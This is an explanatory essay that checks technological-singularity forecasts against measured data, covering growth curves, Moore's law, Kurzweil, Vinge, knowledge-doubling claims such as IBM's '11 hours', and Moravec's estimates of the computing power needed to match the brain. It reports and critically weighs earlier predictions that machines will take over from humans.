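# Predictions that computing growth will carry information beyond human questions, and how far such extrapolations can be trusted

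## What is predicted, and the arithmetic behind it

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, engineers and popular writers have predicted that computing will grow until people can no longer keep up with what it produces. They extrapolate, extending patterns in past data into the future. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this in an essay on what he called the Singularity. Writers now mostly use the term technological singularity for a supposed point after which technical change, usually driven by machine intelligence, is too fast or too strange to predict.

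The popular form of the prediction has three steps. Computing power grows exponentially (the computing claim). Information, or answers, will therefore arrive faster than people can ask for them or take them in (the information claim). Machines will therefore take over from humans, as successors or as rulers (the takeover claim). A graph of computer speed doesn't establish either inference. Even Vinge, who believed all three claims, could imagine the sequence failing partway. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

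### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per period. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is also constant. The quantity eventually becomes enormous, but it never reaches infinity.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) gives the example of a population of 100 million in the year 1 that takes about 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, then 125. Continued forever, these intervals add up to about 2,000 years, by which time the population is infinite. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster fitted a similar curve to real population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, although the exact day was mostly a joke.

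A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg writes it as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X′ is the speed at which X grows, r is a growth rate and K is the ceiling. He points out that knowledge could follow such a curve if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts.

The table starts all three at 1.

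| Year | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Hyperbolic (infinite in year 100) | Logistic (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 60 | 64 | 2.5 | 39.3 |
| 80 | 256 | 5 | 72.1 |
| 90 | 512 | 10 | 83.8 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 91.2 |

The hyperbolic curve in this example is the slowest of the three for more than ninety years, and it overtakes the exponential only about five weeks before the end. In year 20 the logistic and exponential values are almost the same, so a ceiling can be undetectable in early data. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves.

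A growing quantity reaches infinity in finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. They do if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, but if the tenth doubling takes a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as long, the total grows without limit and the curve stays finite at every date. Sandberg discusses a general equation for knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, in which g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when φ is at all above 1. Yet growth with φ = 1.01 looks almost the same as growth with φ = 1, because while knowledge grew a thousandfold, its percentage growth rate would rise by only about 7 percent, for example from 2 percent a year to 2.14 percent.

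### Moore's law

The best-known evidence for the computing claim comes from a short trade-magazine article, Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Moore asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its package over more of them, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50, and it had been roughly doubling every year. Moore expected this rate to hold in the short term. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

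Moore had very little data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real data points on Moore's graph, which show 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, represents a single component and predates integrated circuits. EEJournal counts all five. Moore extended the three-year trend by ten years, and doubling 64 ten times gives 65,536 components. As Brooks says, the extrapolation worked.

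Ten years later, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, separated the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which multiply to 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from circuit and device "cleverness", chiefly from using chip space that earlier designs had devoted to isolation and wiring. Moore saw no early end to larger chips or finer lines. But the densest memory design of 1975 had left little space to fill, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

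The Computer History Museum's *1965* instead attributes the longer doubling time to newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. Moore's published explanation is that gains from clever design were running out. He estimated how much more each cause of growth could contribute, which is a better way to extrapolate than extending the trend line. Both versions of Moore's law, with a doubling time of one year or two, describe the number of components on a chip and include no measure of knowledge or answers.

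### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) makes the much larger claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that progress speeds up because the more capable methods from one stage help create the next. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, and Kurzweil concludes from this that the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially.

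Any one method of improving computers, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, but he expected a different technology to take over and computing to keep growing. His main evidence was a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from throughout the twentieth century, plotted by speed per thousand dollars. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on it, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. The doubling time had shortened from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

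The expectation of a successor rests on four earlier shifts from one computing technology to the next, and on the argument that demand for computing will fund the search for another. This is real evidence, but it doesn't show which technology will come next or whether it will be ready when the old one stops improving.

Two of Kurzweil's most repeated figures depend on how one counts progress within each decade. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the world would see a century of progress (at the 2001 rate) in 25 calendar years and some 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. Both figures follow if one counts every decade at the speed reached at its end. For the first, ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 100 years of progress. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the totals are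 about 67 and 14,800 years. Kurzweil also held that the acceleration was itself increasing, which would raise the smooth totals.

Kurzweil's curve stays finite. He wrote that the growth rates would be "extraordinarily large" but would look infinite only to people as they are now. Sandberg is not sure that the model supports this conclusion. Kurzweil assumes that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate, independent of knowledge. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, as the feedback in his own law would suggest, the equations would reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil, in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, tentatively ruled out growth that fast because he found infinite information so unlikely.

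### More information than people can ask for

Vinge's essay extrapolates from computer hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes, the first three of which depended on better hardware. Single computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

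Once a machine surpasses human intelligence, the argument no longer depends on the hardware trend. Such a machine would also be better than people at designing minds, so each generation would produce the next one sooner. Vinge took this idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge expected software to be the harder part, with many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware became substantially more powerful than the brain.

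Vinge also described what would count against his prediction. If people could not automate the design of better hardware, performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "wake up". The same could happen if the brain computes far more than most researchers believed. At a workshop in 1992, the majority thought that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away, but one minority suspected that the computers of the time might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

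He offered little more than an impression about information itself. When he began writing science fiction in the 1960s, radical ideas took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that his own imagination might be failing.

The infinite version of the prediction comes from *The Socio-technological Singularity*, which the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web in 1997 and revised in 2002. He claimed that scientific discovery doubles about every 15 years and that better communication is shortening that period. If the period shrank to zero, "an infinite amount of knowledge would be generated in a finite time". Heylighen attributed this step to Vinge ("Vinge would argue"), but according to Sandberg, Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model. The essay describes an exponential runaway, which would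 not reach infinity in a finite time.

Heylighen acknowledged that his supporting data were thin. He cited a chart by Peter Peeters of the delay between a dozen or so discoveries and their practical use. The delays fall along a line that reaches zero in 2000, which implies that people would apply every later invention as soon as they made it. In a later paper, Heylighen collected four estimates for the singularity: 2005 to 2030 from Vinge, 2026 from von Foerster's population curve, 2045 from Kurzweil, and 2052, give or take ten years, from Johansen and Sornette. The population curve had already failed as a forecast, because population growth stopped following it after 1962 as families became smaller. Heylighen answered that the acceleration may have moved from the number of people to their health, education and capacity to innovate, though he admitted that this is hard to measure.

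He also warned readers not to take the models too literally. He wrote that the date for infinity may change, or disappear, depending on the variable and the range of data. He did believe that information and intelligence are not subject to the limits that stop material growth, and that some fundamental transition was likely in the first half of this century.

Heylighen also reports an "information singularity" from the computer scientist Jacques Vallée. Extrapolating from the growth of computer networks, Vallée noted that at some point all existing information would become available instantly everywhere. This claim is about the delivery of information, so a perfect network could fulfill it without adding any new facts. The growth would then end, since nothing can arrive faster than instantly.

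Vallée had earlier rejected forecasts of infinite growth. Meyer and Vallee (1975) argued in *The dynamics of long-term growth* that technology in many fields had grown faster than exponentially, as a series of smaller logistic curves. The blog Gralien Report quotes them on a curve with a singular point in 2026: "the forecast of infinite growth in a finite time interval is absurd". They expected some damping very soon, through either "soft regulation" or catastrophe. Popular writers were less careful in citing Vallée. In *Cosmic Trigger Volume II*, written during the Gulf War of 1991, Robert Anton Wilson credited him with the figure that information doubles every 18 months, and wondered whether by 2012 it would double a million times a second.

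None of these writers states that answers will go beyond the questions people ask. Heylighen comes nearest, in a 2014 paper whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*. He predicts that people and their networks will form a "global brain" that achieves omniscience within a few decades, by which he means "knowing everything needed to solve our problems". In a talk on the same theme, he called this a pragmatic version of the divine attribute. Such a system would still be answering questions people had asked.

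A weak version of the information claim is easy to accept. If people can absorb only a fixed amount of information, a supply that grows by a steady amount will eventually exceed it, even without exponential growth. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" of this kind, in which machine intelligence grows linearly and overtakes a constant human level. Both arguments assume that the two sides can be measured on one scale and that the human level stays constant.

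The strong reading, that useful knowledge grows as fast as computing, needs separate evidence, and some of what Sandberg reports is evidence against it. Rescher's law holds that the total number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of investment in research. Each doubling of investment then adds the same number of major findings as the last, so exponential growth in spending produces only linear progress. Second-rate findings may grow in proportion to investment. Kurzweil himself argued, in his discussion with Moravec and Vinge, that the value of a database to its user grows with the logarithm of its size. On that view, a database a thousand times larger is worth perhaps a few times more to its user, and most of the added information does not provide more answers.

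### From surplus to takeover, and the meanings of "singularity"

Vinge and Kurzweil start from much the same hardware trend but disagree about who ends up in charge. Vinge thought the human era would end, and counted physical extinction among the possibilities. He did not think governments could prevent this, because each advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else made it first. Kurzweil agreed that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but he expected people to merge with their machines, so that the resulting intelligence would still represent human civilization and would serve those who chose to remain unenhanced. Chip data cannot settle their disagreement, because it is about rivalry and the machines' goals.

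The word "singularity" hides disagreements like this one. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | What would happen | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Flake |
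| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future from what they know | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears, for instance posthumans succeeding humans | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen |
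| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows a logistic curve and begins to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any |

He sorts most uses of "singularity" into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Authors often combine several, as Vinge did. Some meanings contradict each other, since Modis uses the word for the moment when acceleration ends.

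These claims also require different evidence. Historical growth data can count for or against accelerating change, because that claim describes a process already under way. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since either could begin without showing up earlier in the data.

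## Claims that knowledge doubles every few hours, traced and measured

If useful knowledge grew as fast as computing, answers might well come faster than questions. According to a widely repeated statistic, it grows far faster than that. In *23 Trends for 2023*, the futurist Jim Carroll (2022) wrote that human knowledge doubled every 100 years in 1900, every 25 years by 1945 and every 13 months by 1982, figures he attributed to the American inventor and architect Buckminster Fuller. Carroll added that it was now doubling every 12 hours, and credited Kurzweil. Other writers credit IBM. The 12-hour figure seems to come from an unsourced forecast about recorded information in 2010, which did not come true.

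Much of the confusion comes from treating data, information and knowledge as the same thing. Data are raw records, such as a year of temperature readings, and a disk drive's capacity measures only data. Data become information when someone organizes them into something meaningful, such as a monthly average. The sociologist Daniel Bell, whose definitions appear in the blog Overweening Generalist's *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), kept the word knowledge for the use of information to make judgments, such as when to plant.

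### Two curves under Fuller's name

Writers attribute two curves to Fuller's *Critical Path* (1981). One is the curve Carroll describes, which starts in 1900. The other starts in the year 1, with everything known then as one unit, and doubles by 1500, again by 1750 and again by 1900. Beagle Research's *Company Knowledge* and The Daily Barometer's *Ask Dr. Tech* both attribute this longer curve to the book.

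The longer curve is older than the book. Overweening Generalist traced it to Georges Anderla, an economist who calculated it in 1973 for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Alvin Silverstein repeated it in *Conquest of Death* (1979), where Robert Anton Wilson probably found it. Anderla's later doublings came in 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973. By 1973, according to WordDisk's *Georges Anderla*, total knowledge was 128 times what it had been in the year 1.

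Silverstein presented the starting unit as an arbitrary assumption, and he was describing only scientific and technological knowledge. In *Right Where You Are Sitting Now*, Wilson jokingly called the unit "one jesus" but still applied it to known scientific facts. By 1990, in his *Four Trends That Give Me Hope*, it covered all knowledge, which Anderla had supposedly converted into binary units. The same essay names Fuller, one sentence before Anderla, among writers who had given examples of progress. A reader could easily have confused the two, though nobody has shown that this is how Anderla's curve came to be attributed to Fuller.

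The origin of the shorter curve is less clear. You On AI's *Knowledge Doubling Curve* claims that Fuller tracked patents, scientific publications and documented technical capabilities, and put the doubling time in the 1980s at roughly a decade. Carroll's figure for 1982 is 13 months. According to the Daily Barometer, Fuller counted technical milestones from the first stone tools onward.

*Critical Path* ends with two chronologies, one of scientific discoveries and one of world events since 1895, and someone could count their entries by period. The count would partly reflect Fuller's interests, because the chronology of world events lists his own changes of address alongside television and penicillin. Fuller also used large numbers loosely. He estimated that reaching the Moon had taken two million separate tasks, then added in a footnote that this was "only a magnitude figure". Whether he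 ever calculated the shorter curve remains unconfirmed.

### Eleven hours

The usual source for the IBM claim is IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a marketing paper about the cost of keeping too much data. IBM projected that in four years "the world's information base will be doubling in size every 11 hours". The next sentence shows that "information base" means the global stock of digital data. IBM gave no source or method for the projection.

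Other figures in the same paper make the projection hard to believe. One IBM customer, an American regional bank, was struggling with stored data that doubled in about a year or somewhat longer. Business e-mail was growing by 25 to 30 percent a year, which doubles it in about three years. IBM also mentioned a fear that data would eventually outgrow all available storage, but judged this "probably some time off". Data that doubles every 11 hours grows about 40,000-fold in a week, so if IBM had taken its projection literally, it would have expected storage to run out in 2010.

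The figure is probably older than IBM's paper. In *The rising star of the chief knowledge officer*, whose latest examples date from 2001, the management professor Nick Bontis predicted that the world's "codified knowledge" would double every 11 hours by 2010. He defined codified knowledge as all historical information in printed books and electronic files, and credited the forecast to unnamed library researchers. He wrote that this total had doubled every 30 years early in the twentieth century and every seven years by the 1970s. The doubling time had therefore shrunk by a factor of about four over several decades. To reach 11 hours by 2010, it had to shrink by a further factor of more than 5,000.

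The 11-hour figure circulated among Canadian managers. IT World Canada's *Retain knowledge before it fades, warn experts* repeats it for "recorded information", still with the 2010 deadline. ITBusiness.ca's *Canadian CIOs share creative ways of handling information avalanche* reports a later talk by Bontis to chief information officers, in which he still gave 11 hours but moved the deadline to 2020. If anyone had been measuring the trend, a ten-year delay should have changed the estimate.

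### How data became knowledge

In July 2010, the year IBM's forecast was meant to come true, the trade site TMCnet still recommended the paper as a classic in *A Good Network Management Consideration* (2010). The next year, the blogger Jack Dikian (2011) cited IBM's prediction under the headline *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours*.

The version that spread furthest among the writers traced here comes from Industry Tap's *Knowledge Doubling Curve*. The endnotes of the business book *Rookie Smarts* attribute it to David R. Schilling and date it April 19, 2013. Schilling summarized Fuller's curve without naming a book or page, and wrote that human knowledge was doubling every 13 months on average. He then wrote that, according to IBM, the build-out of the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet) would lead to knowledge doubling every 12 hours.

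IBM's paper mentions neither the internet of things nor any doubling of knowledge. Schilling's version also leaves out the forecast's date, 2010. The forecast had failed three years before Schilling's version appeared, but without the date it could circulate again as a prediction about the future.

The keynote speaker Gerd Leonhard later reposted Schilling's text as "pretty amazing stats" in *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours*. Learning Guild's *Marc My Words* shows Fuller's curve and IBM's forecast as one continuous line on a graph, although the two parts measure different things. Sources also attach different dates to the 13-month figure. Schilling gave it as the average in 2013, and Carroll gave it as Fuller's finding for 1982. A training slide described in Publication Coach's *How writers can adapt to the doubling of human knowledge* lists a doubling time of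 13 months for 2014 and 25 hours for 2025.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontis, about 2001 | Printed books and electronic files | 11 hours | By 2010 |
| IBM, 2006 | Stored digital data | 11 hours | 2010 |
| Bontis again, in ITBusiness.ca | Recorded information | 11 hours | By 2020 |
| Industry Tap, 2013 | Knowledge | 12 hours | No date |
| Beagle Research | Knowledge | 11 hours | By 2014 |
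| Learning Guild | Knowledge | 11 to 12 hours | By 2020 |
| Carroll, 2022 | Knowledge | 12 hours | Already happening |

These repetitions add no evidence, because none of the writers measured anything. The repetition may still have made the claim more convincing, since experiments have found that people tend to believe statements they have seen before.

### What a 12-hour doubling would require

A quantity that doubles every 12 hours doubles 730 times a year, which multiplies it by about 10^220. Starting from a single bit, the number of bits would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, commonly estimated at 10^80, after 266 doublings, or 133 days.

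The storage company EMC (2011) announced an estimate that people and machines would create or copy 1.8 zettabytes of data in 2011 (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes, and a byte is eight bits). Starting from that amount instead of a single bit, the total would pass one bit per atom in about 96 days. Each doubling of storage capacity would delay this by only 12 hours, and storing a million bits in each atom would delay it by ten days. Physical limits on storage would stop the growth much earlier anyway.

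A small new database, or the literature of a week-old field, can keep doubling every 12 hours for a while. But the arithmetic rules out the claim that everything people know, or everything they have recorded, can keep doubling that fast for even half a year.

### Doubling times that contradict one another

The 12-hour figure is one of many such claims. BuildingGreen's *We are living in exponential times* (2008) quotes a claim from the video *Shift Happens* that technical information was doubling every two years and would double every 72 hours by 2010. In 2003, a librarian published a collection of more than a dozen similar statements from newspapers, magazines and conferences of the 1990s and early 2000s, with an account of his attempts to find their sources.

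On 16 March 1998, the London *Times* put the doubling time of human knowledge at ten years. Ten days later, the *Journal of Commerce* put it at five. The figure given at a medical informatics conference in Hong Kong in October 1997 was "every 30 or so years", and in 2001 a magazine published by the drug company Bayer gave 18 months. According to some statements from 1995, knowledge was doubling within days.

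Accelerating growth can't explain these differences, because some later estimates give slower growth than earlier ones. *American Druggist* predicted in 1996 that scientific knowledge would double every two years. In 1999 a Tokyo newspaper gave three to five years for scientific and technological knowledge. The librarian concluded that people were using different measuring instruments, or an inaccurate one, or were guessing. Showing that something has doubled requires measuring it twice in the same way, and he found few cases in which anyone had done so.

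One claim did appear to have a source. In 2000, a scholar said in *American Libraries* that electronic information was doubling every 60 minutes. When the librarian asked him about it, he said he meant electronic records, including short-lived bank transactions and satellite downloads. He got the figure from a colleague, who had read it in an industry report with a method described as "at best, back of envelope". The report also predicted that rate within ten years, but the published quotation gave it as the current rate.

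### How fast measured quantities grow

The most thorough count of the world's digital and analog capacity is *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, which Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published in 2011. They tracked 60 technologies, from paper and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones, between 1986 and 2007. For storage and communication, they estimated how much content each technology could carry if all of it were compressed as tightly as possible. The same song takes up very different amounts of space in different formats, so simply counting bytes would make a wasteful format appear to hold more information.

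General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year, two-way telecommunication by 28 percent, stored information by 23 percent and broadcasting by only 6 percent. Computing capacity therefore doubled about every 18 months, while stored information took more than three years to double. This gap counts against the assumption that information keeps pace with computing.

Estimates from the data-storage industry imply faster growth, but nowhere near a doubling every 11 hours. eWeek's *Will We Run Out of Storage?* describes a study by the research firm IDC, funded by EMC, which forecast that the data created each year would grow from 161 exabytes in 2006 (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte) to 988 by 2010. That is a doubling about every 18 months. IDC's 2011 study found that the world's information was "more than doubling every two years". IDC counted the data created and copied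 each year, whereas IBM's projection covered the total stock. The two can still be compared, because when a stock grows exponentially, the yearly additions to it double at the same rate.

EMC sold storage, so it had as much reason as IBM to make the growth look large, but its study gives a doubling time more than a thousand times longer than IBM's projection for 2010. According to a later paper that IBM hosted, most industry forecasters put the doubling time of worldwide data at 18 to 36 months. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Finding Value in the Information Explosion* reports that most organizations' data grows by 35 to 50 percent a year, which doubles it in about two years.

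A more recent estimate that circulates online, usually without a method, is that people and machines created 147 zettabytes of data in 2024. If that is roughly right, the yearly amount doubled about every two years between 2011 and 2024. The same estimate includes growth of 23 percent a year after 2024, which would lengthen the doubling time to more than three years.

Scientific publications grow much more slowly. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price began measuring science after he stored a set of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* at home and noticed that the heights of the stacks followed an exponential curve. By 1960, according to The Takeaway's *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012), he had concluded that scientific knowledge had grown by 4.7 percent a year since the seventeenth century, doubling every 15 years.

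Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz measured the growth again in 2021, using publication counts from four large databases, and found that the overall total grew by 4.1 percent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. In 2015, Bornmann and Mutz had estimated that it doubled about every nine years in the decades up to 2010. For that estimate they counted the older works that recent papers cite, which leaves out everything nobody cites any more. Even careful researchers' estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on the period and on what they count.

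The librarian found a similar rate in chemistry. The total number of items listed in *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the field's literature, doubled in 17 years, from 9.9 million by 1983 to 19.8 million by 2000. The number of items added each year took about 25 years to double.

| Quantity | Period | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 1.5 years |
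| Data created or copied each year | 2011–2024 | 2 years |
| Two-way telecommunication capacity | 1986–2007 | 2.8 years |
| Stored information | 1986–2007 | 3.3 years |
| Items listed in *Chemical Abstracts* | 1983–2000 | 17 years |
| Scientific publications | Since the seventeenth century | 17 years |

The quantities closest to knowledge have the longest doubling times. Publication counts probably also overstate the growth of knowledge, since papers can repeat one another or turn out to be wrong. Samuel Arbesman, who studies how facts go out of date, pointed out in the same Takeaway report that much of what people are sure of stops being true within a few decades.

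Discoveries can also come to require more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated roughly how many researchers it took to sustain Moore's law by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Growth in chip density looked steady on a graph because companies kept hiring more researchers.

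Progress on chips may continue, since companies can keep adding researchers, and better tools, including AI systems, may make each researcher more productive. But even for Moore's law, the best-known example of steady exponential growth, keeping the doubling time constant required a rapidly growing research effort. A forecaster who extends the curve also assumes that this effort will keep growing or that something will replace it.

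### Why more bits do not mean more answers

Much new data consists of copies. Computerwoche's *Corporate data grows fiftyfold in three years* cites a survey in which about 70 percent of corporate data was duplicated. Copies increase the amount of data without helping anyone answer more questions, as when someone copies an encyclopedia a thousand times.

Finer detail has a similar effect. IBM described financial analysts who used to study a security's behavior using several gigabytes of daily prices. They had since switched to the price and volume of every trade, which increased their data roughly a thousandfold, to terabytes. The extra detail surely helped answer some questions, such as how prices move within a day, but it is unlikely to have answered a thousand times as many.

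Measures of how much information people consume have the same problem. In Language Log's *Tracking a factoid to its lair*, the linguist Mark Liberman traced a *New York Times* claim that people in 2008 consumed three times as much information a day as in 1960. It came from a report by researchers in San Diego, who had defined information as data delivered for use by a person. Measured in bytes, the total consists mostly of video and depends heavily on picture quality. One commenter noted that someone who plays solitaire with the television on would count as consuming far more information after buying a sharper screen.

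People can get answers from data when they have a question and a way to analyze what they collect. IBM's paper also describes aircraft designers who simulate the flow of air around a plane, which generates many terabytes of data and saves them much expensive and risky testing. They know what they want to find out before they generate the data.

Most stored data has no such purpose, and IBM mainly argued that the more of it a company keeps, the longer its staff take to find anything. Five American banks had each paid a $1.25 million fine because they could not retrieve e-mails demanded of them, and a drug company had to search 30 million messages for a single court case.

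## From faster computers to robots ruling the earth

The prediction that robots will take over depends on computers matching and then surpassing human abilities, not on knowledge doubling every few hours. In the late 1990s, the physicist Michio Kaku, writing in The Independent's *Technological Notes*, described AI experts who boasted that robots would surpass human intelligence by 2050 and inherit the earth. According to Kaku, scientists at Carnegie Mellon University regarded robots as humanity's Darwinian successors.

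Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, published the most detailed argument of this kind. He predicted that computers would become as powerful as the human brain and that software would then make them do what the brain does. Machines would go on to outperform people at everything and end up holding power.

Moravec's evidence gets weaker at each step. His hardware forecast rested on price data going back to 1900 and an estimate of the brain's computing power. His software forecast rested on programs that began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles once computers were fast enough. To argue that machines would surpass people, he had chess and the fact that one robot can copy whatever another has learned. His prediction that machines would hold power rested on little more than an expectation that companies would come to run without people. Each step could also happen without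 the next. People could have cheap computing without knowing how to program a mind, a machine that equals people need not surpass them, and a machine that surpasses them may still belong to someone.

### The brain measured in computer instructions

A brain-equivalence estimate is an estimate of how many computer operations per second would match a human brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

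Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, was about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Ten years later, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he scaled by weight instead. The part of the retina that processes images is only a tenth of a millimeter thick and weighs about 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy, and he rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS.

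Both versions assume that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and that a program can reproduce what the brain does without simulating its cells. The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec acknowledged was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was counting on efficient programs that would imitate about a thousand neurons at a time.

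Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. One used IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the closeness of the contest seemed to confirm the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

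The other check used memory. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which Moravec attributed to people's preference for machines that respond at human speed. This check also relied on a guess, that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte. The brain would then hold 100 million megabytes, which at the same ratio again corresponds to 100 million MIPS.

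Large errors in Moravec's estimate make little difference to the date he predicts. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. Even the ten-billionfold gap that a minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop suspected would close in about 66 years.

### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* (1988) put the brain's computing power at only 10 trillion operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate tenfold but still expected home computers to reach it before 2030. By his account, the doubling time had meanwhile shortened from two years to about one.

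Readers have since argued about whether Moravec forecast humanlike minds by 2010 or only the hardware for them. A critic who took him to mean minds suggested that he had quietly moved the date after ten years had passed. Defenders replied that the disputed sentence is about the hardware that would exist if a trend continued. The book supports the defenders. It puts "human equivalence" forty years away, or about 2028, and describes robots working alongside people in half a century. In 1998 Moravec also explained that the first sufficiently powerful supercomputers would not produce humanlike machines, because nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less.

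The predicted dates for hardware were fairly accurate. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop machines for about $5 million, and it ran at just over 10 trillion operations per second. Sony's PlayStation 5, which went on sale in 2020 for $499, has about the same rated speed.

| Forecast made | Brain estimate per second | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations | $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Reached in 2003 |
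| 1988 | 10 trillion operations | $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Reached by 2020, counting graphics chips |
| 1998 | 100 trillion instructions | Largest supercomputers by about 2008 | Exceeded tenfold in 2008 by IBM's Roadrunner |
| 1998 | 100 trillion instructions | Home computer before 2030 | Reached in 2025 by a $2,000 graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 |

The predictions for home machines succeed only if we count the peak speed of graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. These chips are well suited to retina-like image processing but can't run every program at that speed. Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, and by that measure home computers are still far behind. A 16-core desktop processor running at five billion cycles per second, with each core completing four instructions per cycle, executes about 0.3 trillion instructions per second, or about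 a thirtieth of his 1988 estimate and a three-hundredth of his 1998 one.

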